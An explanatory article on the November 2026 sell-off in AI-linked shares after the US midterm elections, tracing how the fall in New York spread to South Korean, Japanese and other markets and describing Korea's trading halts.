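# How the November 2026 AI sell-off spread to Asian, European and Indian markets

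## The fall in New York on 5 November 2026 and its causes

The November 2026 AI sell-off was a steep fall in the prices of shares linked to artificial intelligence. It followed the US midterm elections of Tuesday 3 November. The heaviest day in New York was Thursday 5 November, when the Nasdaq Composite, the index of all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 5.5%. Kageyama (2026) reported in *Asian benchmarks decline after AI worries send Wall Street tumbling* that Japan's Nikkei 225 was down 5.7% and South Korea's KOSPI 7.4% by midday on Friday in Asia. European shares fell less, India's main indices barely moved in early trading, and US chip shares recovered part of their losses later that Friday.

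Investors were selling the AI trade, the shares they had bought because they expected the companies to profit from spending on AI. Much of that spending goes into data centres, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. A developer first needs land, permits and a power supply, and then buys processors from Nvidia or Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), memory chips from Micron, power and cooling equipment from Vertiv, turbines from GE Vernova, and electricity from producers such as Vistra and Constellation Energy. If building slows, all of these companies sell less. Their shares can fall well before their orders do, because a share price reflects the profits that investors expect for years ahead.

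The companies that order the computing power fall into two groups with very different finances. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, known as hyperscalers, can pay for much of what they build with profits from their other businesses. "Neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius rent out AI chips as their main business and rely far more on borrowed money.

By November 2026 the AI trade had become a large part of the US market. Stock and Thornton (2026) report in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States* that technology companies made up more than half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The index had more than doubled in four years. Larger companies count for more in the index, so a 1% move in Nvidia shifts it more than a 1% move in almost any other share.

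### From the October record to the election

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite both closed at record highs on 6 October. According to KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report, the Composite had entered a correction (a fall of more than 10% from its latest peak) in March. It then set new records in early June, nearly entered another correction in late July, and recovered in September.

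AI shares weakened from the middle of October. On 22 October the Composite lost 2.6% and the S&P 500 lost 1.2%, the S&P's worst day since July (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026*, 2026). Borrowing had also become more expensive, as the yield on the 10-year US Treasury bond, a benchmark for other long-term interest rates, rose above 5.30% that month. According to Ehsan's *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week* (2026), the S&P 500 had its fourth consecutive weekly loss in the week of the sell-off.

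On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress and a string of governorships. The governorships mattered more for data centres. New governors in Ohio, Georgia, Michigan, New Mexico and Texas had campaigned on stopping or pausing construction statewide, Stock and Thornton reported, and the winners in New York and Oregon had promised to extend existing pauses. About 40% of the country's pending data-centre capacity was in states whose newly elected governors had made such promises, according to Cleanview, a market intelligence company. Voters had also approved, or were on course to approve, 46 local measures that hold up development, including at least 17 bans on large data centres.

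Wall Street at first rallied after the midterm elections. On Wednesday 4 November the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, rose 1,569 points, or 3%. That was its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Oil fell more than 8% the same day, and investors seemed to hope that divided government would make policy steadier.

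The AI trade did not share in it. Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv 13% because investors feared pauses in data-centre construction, and Micron lost 7%. Amazon and Microsoft each gained more than 6%. Some investors reasoned that the hyperscalers would spend less and keep more cash if the states made building harder.

### The session of 5 November

Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026) described a mixed market early on Thursday, with AI chip companies down again while other firms rose on good earnings. Most shares were up at some point that morning, but not the largest ones. Because those dominate the market's total value, US shares lost more than $2 trillion in the first hour. In the afternoon Gioino still counted four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors up, but all 11 closed lower.

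The S&P 500 fell 4.4% to close at 7,353.73, and the Dow fell 1,833 points to 51,523.06, according to Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 1,421.52 points to 24,315.00, which put it in a correction, 11.9% below its October record. All three had their worst day since April 2025, when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. The Nasdaq 100, which holds the exchange's 100 largest non-financial companies, fell 6.4%, its worst day since March 2020.

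Chip shares fell much further. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, dropped 12.25%, also its worst day since March 2020. AMD lost 17.3%. *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) reports that two memory makers, Micron and Sandisk, fell 17% and 22% respectively. The article was published by the World Socialist Web Site, a political outlet, and drew partly on the *Financial Times*.

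The table compares the two sessions after the election, using figures from the Associated Press, KSL, Gioino, the World Socialist Web Site, The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026). The last column shows the two daily moves compounded.

| | 4 November | 5 November | Both days |
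|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +3.0% | −3.4% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4.2% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | about −12% |
| Micron | −7% | −17% | about −23% |
| CoreWeave | about −10% | −9.8% | about −19% |
| Microsoft | over +6% | −3.6% | over +2% |
| Amazon | over +6% | −2.2% | over +3% |

Thursday's sell-off was partly general, but over the two days together the Dow hardly moved, and Microsoft and Amazon ended higher than they had been on election day. The lasting losses were in the companies that supply data centres and those that borrow to fill them.

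The VIX, an index of the price swings that investors expect in the S&P 500, jumped by about 70%, its largest one-day rise since December 2024, to a seven-month high. Investors bought US government bonds, which raised bond prices and so lowered yields. The 10-year Treasury yield slipped from 4.90% to 4.84%, the lowest in two months.

### How much value disappeared

Headlines that day reported losses of $2.3 trillion to $3.2 trillion. These are falls in market value, which is a company's share price times its number of shares. Sunny K S (2026), in *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100*, explains that such a loss takes no cash out of the companies themselves. A $10 drop in the share price wipes $10 billion off a firm that has issued one billion shares, yet the firm has as much money in the bank as before.

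The figures differ mainly because they cover different groups of companies. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, gave $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq 100. CNN gave the same figure for the Nasdaq Composite, under a headline about "the stock market". Stock and Thornton of Bloomberg gave $2.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100.

A 6.4% fall that removes $2.5 trillion implies that the Nasdaq 100 companies were worth about $39 trillion the evening before. A 5.5% fall that removes the same amount from the Composite implies about $45 trillion. Every company in the Nasdaq 100 is also in the Composite, so if both reports were exactly right, the thousands of smaller companies in the Composite lost almost nothing in total on a day when every sector fell. Bloomberg's $2.3 trillion for the Nasdaq 100 and CNN's $2.5 trillion for the Composite are more consistent. The gap is small enough that rounding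 and method could account for it, since the Nasdaq 100 limits the weight of its biggest members and its percentage fall is therefore only an approximate guide to lost value. The $2.5 trillion does not cover US shares as a whole in either case.

Shortly before the close, Gioino put the loss across all US stocks at $3 trillion. The World Socialist Web Site gave $3.2 trillion for Wall Street at the end of the day. Some coverage has attributed the $3 trillion loss to the S&P 500 alone, which looks too high. That index normally accounts for around four-fifths of US market value, so its share of a $3.2 trillion loss would be closer to $2.6 trillion.

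### Why investors sold

Most commentators that day first pointed to the election. Michael O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told Reuters that the lasting theme would be a slower data-centre buildout, especially because Democrats had won so many governorships. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028.

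The worry centred on Texas, which has some 248 data centres in planning, around a quarter of the national total, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised to halt new approvals until the state had passed new laws. New York had set a precedent in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium. Long and Webb (2026) reported in *'I wouldn't call it panic'* that AI advocates feared at the time that it would embolden Democrats in other states.

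It is far less clear how much a pause would cost the industry. The Japanese bank Nomura thought a federal moratorium was unlikely but a temporary state-level pause was possible, according to Business Today's *BT Explainer* (2026). Congress would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses, to pass a national pause, whereas governors can act on permits within their own states. EconoTimes reported that Nomura also expected the 2027 buildout to suffer less in the near term, because work on much of it had begun, and considered projects for 2028 the most exposed. Hinojosa's plan would reportedly spare projects already under construction.

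Two further facts count against the gloomier forecasts. Before the vote, Texas's outgoing Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already told the state's environmental agency to pause data-centre permits during a review. Earlier local bans had also held up little capacity. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the total at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. But the local record probably understates what a state could do, because developers can often get round a county's ban by building in the next county, and a ban across all of Texas would be much harder to avoid.

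AI shares had already been swinging for months, the Associated Press noted, on worries that expensive credit would slow construction. Neoclouds are the most exposed. James Sullivan, an analyst at JPMorgan, said they now paid substantially more than the hyperscalers to raise new money. On 5 November the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27 million a year to protect $10 million of debt. CoreWeave's shares had been falling since long before the vote, and by Thursday's close they were 76% below their peak of June 2025.

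Interest rates in general cannot explain why the crash came that Thursday, because they were falling. The 10-year yield stood at 4.95% on election night and fell on each of the next two days. But the extra interest that lenders wanted from the weaker AI borrowers did rise. The threat of a pause could itself push that up, since a company whose data centre opens late still owes interest in the meantime. So these two explanations overlap a good deal.

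Others thought prices had gone too high. Nvidia's shares rose about 239%, 171% and 39% in the three years before 2026, reaching nearly thirteen times their starting price. Ed Yardeni, president of Yardeni Research, called the buildout "too frenzied and speculative" and welcomed a slowdown because he thought a bubble would do less harm deflating than bursting. The World Socialist Web Site argued that the election set off the fall but was not its underlying cause. Qualcomm added to the doubts about chip companies when it missed forecasts on Wednesday and blamed the cost of memory chips for hurting sales. Its shares fell 9.5% on Thursday.

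The closing prices partly support this camp. Working back from Thursday's close, the Nasdaq Composite was already about 8% below its record on election day, before anyone knew the results. Roughly two-thirds of the correction had therefore happened by then. High valuations and costly credit are likelier causes of that part, although investors may also have sold in October because they expected the Democrats to win. The election better explains what followed, especially on Wednesday, when investors sold Vertiv and Vistra and bought Amazon. Fear of data-centre pauses is a less convincing explanation for the fall in all 11 sectors a day later. Keith Lerner, chief investment officer at Truist Advisory Services, saw the week's swings as more of a knee-jerk reaction than a guide to how technology shares would do under a Democratic Congress. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech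 companies amid AI risks* (2026) cited Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who attributed the selling to a growing number of "headline" risks around AI.

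## How a fall in New York reaches markets that open later

New York's regular session on Thursday 5 November ended at 21:00 GMT, and Seoul and Tokyo opened three hours later, on Friday morning local time. The table gives the regular trading hours for that week, after London and New York had put their clocks back. Closing auctions can shift the end of a session by a few minutes.

| Exchange | Local time | GMT | Wait after New York's close |
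|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 09:30–16:00 | 14:30–21:00 | |
| Seoul | 09:00–15:30 | 00:00–06:30 | 3 hours |
| Tokyo | 09:00–11:30, 12:30–15:30 | 00:00–02:30, 03:30–06:30 | 3 hours |
| Taipei | 09:00–13:30 | 01:00–05:30 | 4 hours |
| Mumbai | 09:15–about 15:30 | 03:45–about 10:00 | 6¾ hours |
| London | 08:00–16:30 | 08:00–16:30 | 11 hours |

No Asian exchange was open during Thursday's fall in New York, so investors there could first respond on Friday 6 November. When New York reopened at 14:30 GMT that day, all four Asian exchanges had closed. Taipei had been shut for nine hours, Seoul and Tokyo for eight, and Mumbai for four and a half. Friday's closing prices in Asia therefore reflected all of Thursday's session in New York but none of Friday's. London's last two hours of trading overlap with New York's first two, so London investors saw only the start of the US sell-off before their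 market closed on Thursday. On Friday they were still trading when New York opened, which left time for a partial recovery that afternoon.

Since 14 September, investors in Seoul have been able to trade in a second session from 16:00 to 20:00 local time, or 07:00 to 11:00 GMT (Lee, 2026, *Korea Exchange to extend trading until 8 pm*). That session still ended three and a half hours before New York reopened. The exchange had also planned an early-morning session, in which investors could have traded on overnight news, but postponed it to the end of 2027 (김, 2026, *한국거래소, 프리마켓 도입 내년 말로 연기···애프터마켓은 올 9월 시행*).

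News can also reach Asia first. Wednesday's session in Seoul ran from 19:00 on Tuesday to 01:30 on Wednesday, New York time, so Asian investors could trade on the first US election results before Wall Street opened. Asian chipmakers and data-centre suppliers had already fallen sharply on Wednesday and Thursday, according to AsiaOne's *Asia stocks crumble after AI rout rocks US markets* (2026), a Reuters report. In *AI“坏消息”冲击，日韩股市收盘大幅下跌*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 李 and 张 (2026) put the KOSPI's two-day loss at 10.98%, with a fall of 6.02% on Friday. That implies a fall of about 5.3% on Thursday, before New York had opened, so the Wall Street crash cannot have caused all of Asia's losses.

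### Prices that move overnight

Tokyo shares don't trade on their own exchange while it is closed, but close substitutes for them trade elsewhere or at other hours. One is the index future, a contract that fixes a price today for the value of an index on a later date. Nikkei 225 futures trade overnight in Osaka, and also in Chicago. When US shares fall, traders sell these futures, and by morning their price may be 5% below the index's last close. When Tokyo opens, dealers can buy the cheaper futures, sell the shares in the index and keep the difference as profit. Share prices then fall towards the level of the futures because dealers are selling and others are reluctant to pay the previous day's price.

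US-listed shares of foreign companies work in a similar way. Taiwan's TSMC, the largest contract maker of chips, has American depositary receipts in New York, each of which stands for five of its shares in Taipei. An investor can work out the Taipei price that a receipt implies:

implied Taipei price = receipt price in US dollars × Taiwan dollars per US dollar ÷ 5

If the receipt falls 10% overnight and the exchange rate doesn't change, the share price it implies also falls 10%. TSMC's receipts often cost more than the shares behind them because Taiwan restricts the conversion of shares into receipts, so the overnight change in their price is a better guide to the Taipei opening than their price level.

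Asian shares kept falling after the opening, so the adjustment of opening prices to New York's fall explains only part of the decline. The KOSPI opened only 2.24% lower and the Nikkei about 1.2% lower, according to 凤凰网's *剧震，跨过了太平洋，亚太一片大跌* (2026). Within two minutes the KOSPI was down more than 8%. The Nikkei was later down more than 7% and closed 5.96% lower.

Those opening figures probably understate how much investors already knew. An index uses a share's previous price until the share trades again, and heavy selling often delays the first trade. In Seoul, shares in the two biggest companies, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, switched temporarily to single-price auctions. 李 and 张 reported that the KOSPI dropped quickly once normal trading in them resumed. Stale prices explain the Nikkei's long slide less well, which suggests that investors kept selling during the day.

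### Lower expected sales for suppliers

Factories in South Korea and Taiwan make many of the processors and memory chips used in US data centres, so when construction of those centres pauses, investors also lower their sales forecasts for the chipmakers.

Many of these forecasts depend on the same few customers. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described an AI supply chain that relies on the investment decisions of five large technology companies. It warned that bad news could lead investors to cut their profit forecasts for many AI-related businesses at once. Analysts' forecasts of hyperscaler investment in 2028 had also risen, from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by July 2026. Nomura thought data-centre projects for 2028 were the most exposed to new permit rules.

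Asian investors also had news about Microsoft to consider. 李 and 张 cited analysts who blamed Friday's fall in Seoul partly on reports, the evening before, that the company was tightening control over its data-centre business. A decision by a large customer can reduce a supplier's sales whatever happens to US share prices.

But a delay alone looks too small to explain the falls. If all of a supplier's future profits arrived one year late, at a discount rate of 10% a year, the company would be worth 1/1.10 of its former value, or about 9% less. State-level pauses would delay only some orders from one country, yet SK Hynix was down more than 12% early on Friday and Samsung more than 10%. Investors must also have expected less spending in total, or become unwilling to pay as much for the same profits. Andreas Lipkow, an analyst at the broker CMC Markets, described both in trend.at's *Leitbörsen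 in Asien geben stark nach* (2026). He thought that data-centre projects that had seemed certain might come under review, and that investors were increasingly questioning the high valuations of AI shares.

### Selling by global funds

A fund that owns shares in many countries may sell in all of them because of a loss in one. Some funds do this by rule. They aim for a steady level of risk, and set the amount they hold as follows:

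holding = target volatility ÷ expected volatility

On 5 November the VIX rose by about 70%. A volatility-targeting fund that used the VIX as its measure of expected volatility would have cut its holdings to 1/1.7 of their former size, selling about 41% of its shares. Most volatility-targeting funds use average volatility over weeks or months, so their sales are smaller and spread over several days.

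Withdrawals from global funds have a similar effect, because the manager has to raise cash and may sell whatever is easiest to sell, such as shares in large companies in Seoul or Tokyo. Managers who lose money in New York often own Asian shares too. *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, a summary of the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 stability report, noted that investment funds and other non-banks handle most of the foreign portfolio money that goes into emerging markets.

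If global funds were selling everything, shares with no connection to AI should have fallen too, and in Tokyo they did. All 33 sectors of the exchange fell on Friday, with food and property companies among the worst, and the broad TOPIX index lost 5.90%, almost as much as the Nikkei. Fewer orders for data centres cannot explain such a broad fall. In mainland China, 凤凰网 reported that banks and insurers rose at the opening while chip and communications shares fell, which fits the supplier explanation better. Broad selling does not prove that foreigners were responsible, since frightened local investors sell shares in food companies too. Seoul and Mumbai publish daily figures on foreign investors' purchases and sales, which are a more direct check.

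Gains on bonds probably reduced funds' need to sell elsewhere. The April summary had warned that shares and bonds were now more likely to fall together, which would leave a fund that held both with losses on both. But on 5 November US government bonds rose, and AsiaOne reported that bonds in Asia were about to do the same, so these funds could offset part of their losses on shares.

### Forced selling by investors who borrowed

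A loss can force investors who have borrowed to sell. Suppose an investor holds $100 of shares, half of it bought with borrowed money, and the lender requires the loan to stay at or below half the value of the shares. A 10% fall leaves $90 of shares and $40 of the investor's own money. To get back to half, the investor must sell $10 of shares and repay $10 of the loan. An investor who had borrowed $75 of the $100, under a limit of three-quarters, would have to sell $30. These sales push prices down further, and other borrowers may then reach their limits.

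Selling spreads across borders when a lender treats a client's shares in every market as security for one loan. Hedge funds borrow this way from prime brokers, which are usually large banks. A fund that lost money on Nvidia on Thursday could have met a margin call from its broker by selling SK Hynix on Friday. Daily price limits can also change which shares investors sell. In Seoul a share may fall by up to 30% in a day, so a seller can usually find a buyer. Where the limit is 5% or 10%, buyers may disappear once a share reaches it, and the investor has to sell something else.

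Investors had borrowed heavily to buy these shares. The Bank of England found in July that hedge funds' borrowing and related balances with prime brokers had risen by around 40% in a year to a record, and that funds had concentrated more of their positions in sectors such as semiconductors. fnnews (2026) reported that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, later raised concerns about borrowing by retail investors as well.

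Leveraged exchange-traded funds automatically add to the selling. A fund that aims for twice the daily return of an index starts the day with $200 of exposure for every $100 of investors' money. If the index falls 5%, the exposure shrinks to $190 and the investors' money to $90. The fund then sells $10 to bring its exposure down to $180, twice the investors' money, for the next day. US leveraged funds held around $200 billion in the summer. If all of that had been investors' money in twofold funds that tracked the Nasdaq 100, the index's 6.4% fall would have required sales of about $26 billion. That is a rough upper estimate for twofold funds, and only about 1% of the value the index lost. But the funds tend to trade near the close, and large orders placed in a short time can move prices disproportionately.

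### How one company moves an index

The effect of a company on its index follows from simple arithmetic:

contribution = index weight × price change

The change in the index is the sum of all the companies' contributions. Mauck (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* that a share with a weight of 0.5% takes only 0.075 percentage points off a fund when it falls 15%. A smaller fall in Nvidia lowers the fund by far more.

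Nvidia's weight in the S&P 500 on the eve of the crash was probably around 7%. Mauck gave 7.58% for a large S&P 500 fund, but that was in March. *Beneath the Index*, from the newsletter Der Stieg (2026), reports that in the week after 20 November Nvidia rose 19.88% and added 83.13 points to an index that had started at 6,910.39. Nvidia alone therefore lifted the index by 1.20%, and dividing that by Nvidia's own rise gives a weight of about 6.1%. The weight on 4 November was probably higher, because Nvidia fell about twice as far as the index the next day.

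Nvidia, the largest company in the S&P 500, fell 9.3%. If it made up 7% of the index, its fall accounted for about 0.65 percentage points of the index's 4.4% drop, or only about a seventh (some 50 of the roughly 340 points lost). Weights of 6.1% and 7.58% give 0.56 and 0.70 percentage points, so the uncertainty about Nvidia's weight matters little.

The same calculation works for groups of companies and helps explain why one shock moves some indices more than others. Suppose AI companies everywhere fall 10% and all other shares don't move. An index with half its value in AI companies falls 5%, and one with a twentieth falls 0.5%. According to the Bank of England, AI companies made up around half of the S&P 500 in June, up from a quarter in 2022. The Bank found that the concentration was greatest in the United States and East Asia, where the largest companies in the supply chain are listed,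 and that UK indices were considerably less exposed. Samsung and SK Hynix alone make up a very large share of the KOSPI.

### Spillover and contagion

When a price move in one market affects prices in another, economists call the effect a spillover. Contagion is a spillover stronger than the usual links between the two markets would produce. South Korean memory makers regularly sell to US data centres, so a fall in Seoul after bad news about those data centres may be an ordinary spillover rather than contagion.

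An obvious test is to see whether two markets move together more closely in a crisis. Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon showed in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002) why this test misleads. Suppose that Seoul's daily return is a fixed multiple of New York's plus some local noise. When New York becomes more volatile, its share of the movement in Seoul rises and the local noise matters less. The measured correlation therefore goes up even though the multiple has not changed. Their correction is

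ρ = ρ* ÷ √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²))

where ρ* is the correlation during the crisis, δ is the proportional rise in the variance of returns in the market where the crisis began, and ρ is the corrected correlation. If volatility in New York triples, its variance is nine times as high and δ is 8. A measured correlation of 0.87 then corrects to 0.50. If the correlation was 0.50 in calm times too, there was no contagion. Forbes and Rigobon applied this to the crash of 1987, the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997, and found almost no contagion in any of them.

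The November 2026 sell-off would count as contagion only if the corrected correlation between New York and Seoul was clearly higher in the weeks around it than before. Calculating that correlation takes more than one day of data. It also requires matching each New York session with the next one in Seoul, or using returns over two days, as Forbes and Rigobon did to allow for different trading hours. The choice of US index matters too. The KOSPI's 6.0% fall on Friday was slightly larger than the Nasdaq Composite's 5.5% fall but about half the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index's 12.25% fall. If the KOSPI normally moves half as much as US chip shares, a fall of about 6% was to be expected.

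The correction assumes that the shock starts in one known market, that the other market doesn't affect it in return, and that no outside event moves both. This is a weakness here, because the US election was an outside event for both markets and Seoul fell 5.3% before New York opened on Thursday. Giancarlo Corsetti, Marcello Pericoli and Massimo Sbracia also argued in 2005 that the method is biased towards finding no contagion, because of its assumptions about country-specific shocks. Their test on the 1997 Hong Kong crash found contagion to some countries but not to others.

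Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz developed a different measure in 2009. They fit a statistical model in which each market's return depends on recent returns in all the markets, and use it to forecast each market some days or weeks ahead. They divide each market's forecast errors into a part that comes from its own surprises and a part that comes from surprises elsewhere. The spillover index is the average share that comes from elsewhere. If surprises in New York account for 30% of Seoul's errors, and surprises in Seoul for 10% of New York's, the index for the two markets is 20%. A revised version from 2012 also shows which markets have more effect on the others than the others have on them.

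To show large spillovers in this episode, the index would need to rise sharply once the data included the days around 5 November, with most of the increase running from the United States to Asia. Such a rise would not show that the spillovers were abnormal, because the index does not correct for volatility as Forbes and Rigobon do. Studies often calculate the index over a moving window of about 200 days, so one extreme day can keep it high for months. In their 2009 study of 19 stock markets, Diebold and Yilmaz found that volatility spillovers came in bursts around crises, while return spillovers rose gradually.

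### Official warnings

International bodies had been warning about a fall in AI shares for more than a year. In October 2025 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) called valuations stretched and said an abrupt correction could force investors to unwind leveraged positions. The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025) reported the IMF's concern that the largest companies might not earn enough from AI to justify their share prices. That month the Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025), a staff article, argued that the consequences of a fall were likely to grow.

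The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) covers the damage to the wider economy more than to other stock markets. The IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4% compared with the baseline. In a worse case, it expected output losses to be concentrated in technology-heavy regions such as the United States and Asia. It also noted that foreigners own many more US shares than a decade ago, so a fall in New York makes households and funds abroad poorer even if their own markets hold steady.

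In July the Bank of England tested a much more severe scenario, in which US shares fell 45% over six quarters and the extra interest that companies pay on their debt rose by 3.5 percentage points. UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounted for about half of the effect and lower share prices for about 36%, so a country with few AI companies could still suffer quite badly through its lenders. But the S&P 500's loss on 5 November was about a tenth of the fall in the scenario, and a one-day loss does much less harm than a lasting slump.

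By October 2026 the IMF was paying more attention to the links between AI companies. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, counted 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which companies supplied about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a company that received such money gets into trouble, its backer loses money on the investment and a customer. 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reported that the IMF thought an AI correction could spread to global markets through these financing links and investors' own exposures.

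After the sell-off, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) of November warned that disappointing news about AI adoption could spill over to other asset classes and regions. The ECB thought euro-area banks had little direct exposure to AI shares but could lose money through their links with funds and other non-banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November found some amplification of price moves within markets since July, but only limited spillovers across them. That finding covers several months and includes government bonds, so it does not conflict with the large falls in Seoul and Tokyo on 6 November. It suggests that the selling had not spread into a wider financial crisis.

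## South Korea, where trading was halted

South Korean shares had been falling for months before the US election. The KOSPI peaked at 9,385 points on 19 June, and by 15 October it was about 40% lower, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Black Thursday*. On 3 November, before US polls had opened, it fell another 3.59% to 5,648.79. The Thai financial site RYT9 (2026) attributed that loss to disappointing results from some large technology companies and to a sell-off in US chip shares the day before.

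Trading was calmer on Wednesday, 4 November, even though the first US election results were arriving during the session. The KOSPI rose about 0.6% to close at 5,683.80, judging by the point losses reported the next day.

The KOSPI's steep fall began on Thursday 5 November. The index opened 1.82% lower and was down 4.67% by 10:16, when the exchange paused computer-driven selling, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). SK Hynix lost 10% at one point, according to EconoTimes' *Trading Curbs Hit South Korean Indexes as KOSPI Falls 5.6%* (2026). The KOSPI closed at 5,383.80, down 5.28%.

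Korean investors seem to have followed US chip shares rather than the wider US market. The main US indices had risen on Wednesday, but Micron, which competes with Samsung and SK Hynix in memory chips, had fallen 7%.

### Friday's session

The table follows the KOSPI through 6 November, with figures from Park (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Black Friday*, Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) and Kageyama.

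| Local time | KOSPI | Change from Thursday | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 5,263.26 | −2.24% | Opening |
| 09:03 | below 4,953 | more than −8% | Exchange halts all trading for 20 minutes |
| 09:08 | 4,923.47 | −8.55% | Level during the halt |
| 09:34 | | | Exchange pauses computer-driven selling |
| Midday | 4,985.99 | −7.4% | |
| 15:30 | 5,059.69 | −6.02% | Close |

Besides the crash in New York, investors had to consider new comments from Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa. On Thursday, US time, she repeated on CNN her promise to suspend data-centre approvals.

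Just after the halt began, Samsung was down 9.98% and SK Hynix 11.71%. The KOSPI had dropped below 5,000 for the first time since 6 February, with a morning low near 4,911 (송, 2026, *서킷브레이커 발동·5000 붕괴… 코스피 ‘검은 금요일’*). Selling resumed as soon as the market reopened, and prices recovered only slowly. By the close, the index had risen about 3% from its low.

The Kosdaq, a separate market for smaller and more technology-heavy companies, stayed open while the KOSPI was shut. It closed 5.03% lower.

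### How the circuit breaker works

The Korea Exchange halts trading in every share on its main market if the KOSPI falls a set percentage below its previous close and stays there for at least a minute. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) gave the thresholds, shown here with the index levels they implied on 6 November.

| Stage | Fall from previous close | Level on 6 November | Result |
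|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 4,953 | 20-minute halt |
| 2 | 15% | 4,576 | 20-minute halt |
| 3 | 20% | 4,307 | Trading ends for the day |

After a 20-minute halt, the exchange collects orders for ten more minutes and matches them at a single price. Continuous trading restarts about half an hour after the halt is triggered. On Friday, it restarted at around 9:33.

A milder measure, the sidecar, applies only to program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once. If KOSPI 200 futures fall by at least 5% for a minute, the exchange suspends program selling for five minutes. This interrupts the trades by which dealers pass a fall in futures on to share prices. The exchange can't use the sidecar in the first five minutes of the day, which is why the full halt came first on Friday and the sidecar only at 9:34.

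Both brakes had become familiar. Friday's halt was the tenth of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Two came early in the year and a third on 8 June (손, 2026, *'8% 급락한' 코스피, 2주 만에 또 '서킷브레이커' 발동 (상보)*). Others followed on 23 and 26 June, 13, 28 and 29 July, and 15 October. NewsTomato called the 28 July halt the year's eighth, which would make Friday's the eleventh. The counts differ on whether one or two halts occurred between 26 June and 28 July.

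Sidecars were far more common. The exchange had used 62 in 2026 by 25 November, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years, according to 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). That total probably includes pauses in program buying, which the exchange imposes when futures rise sharply. Because sidecars occurred more than once a week on average, they gave investors little indication of how unusual a day was.

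### Whether halts calm selling

NewsTomato reported that a halt is meant to ease excessive anxiety and steady the market. It gives investors time to read the news and lets lenders ask clients for more money before selling the clients' shares. A halt also helps when prices are unreliable. At 9:03 on Friday the market had been open for three minutes, and the single-price auction that followed brought many buyers and sellers together at once.

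The main objection to a trading halt is that it can hasten the selling it is meant to stop. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) that investors who fear being locked in may sell early, which makes the index more likely to reach the threshold for a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Its exchanges paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index had fallen 5%, and closed for the day when it had fallen 7%. On 7 January the fall reached 7% within minutes of the restart, and the regulator suspended the scheme after four trading days. Korea's first two thresholds are seven percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so investors had less reason to rush to sell after Friday's restart.

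The next table compares six of Korea's 2026 trading halts with the same day's close. The June figures come from NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커…올해 네번째 발동* (2026), The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) and 김 (2026), in *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커*. The July closes come from 손 (2026), in *코스피 장중 6000선 깨져…10.8% 하락 마감*, and 최 (2026), in *[속보] 코스피 6000선 아래서 장 마감…코스피·코스닥 연 이틀 서킷브레이커*.

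| Date | Time of halt | Change at halt | Change at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | 14:33 | −8.07% | about −10% |
| 26 June | about 12:10 | more than −8% | between −5% and −6% |
| 28 July | 10:13 | −8.02% | −10.84% |
| 29 July | | at least −8% | −5.98% |
| 15 October | 12:38 | at least −8% | −7.57% |
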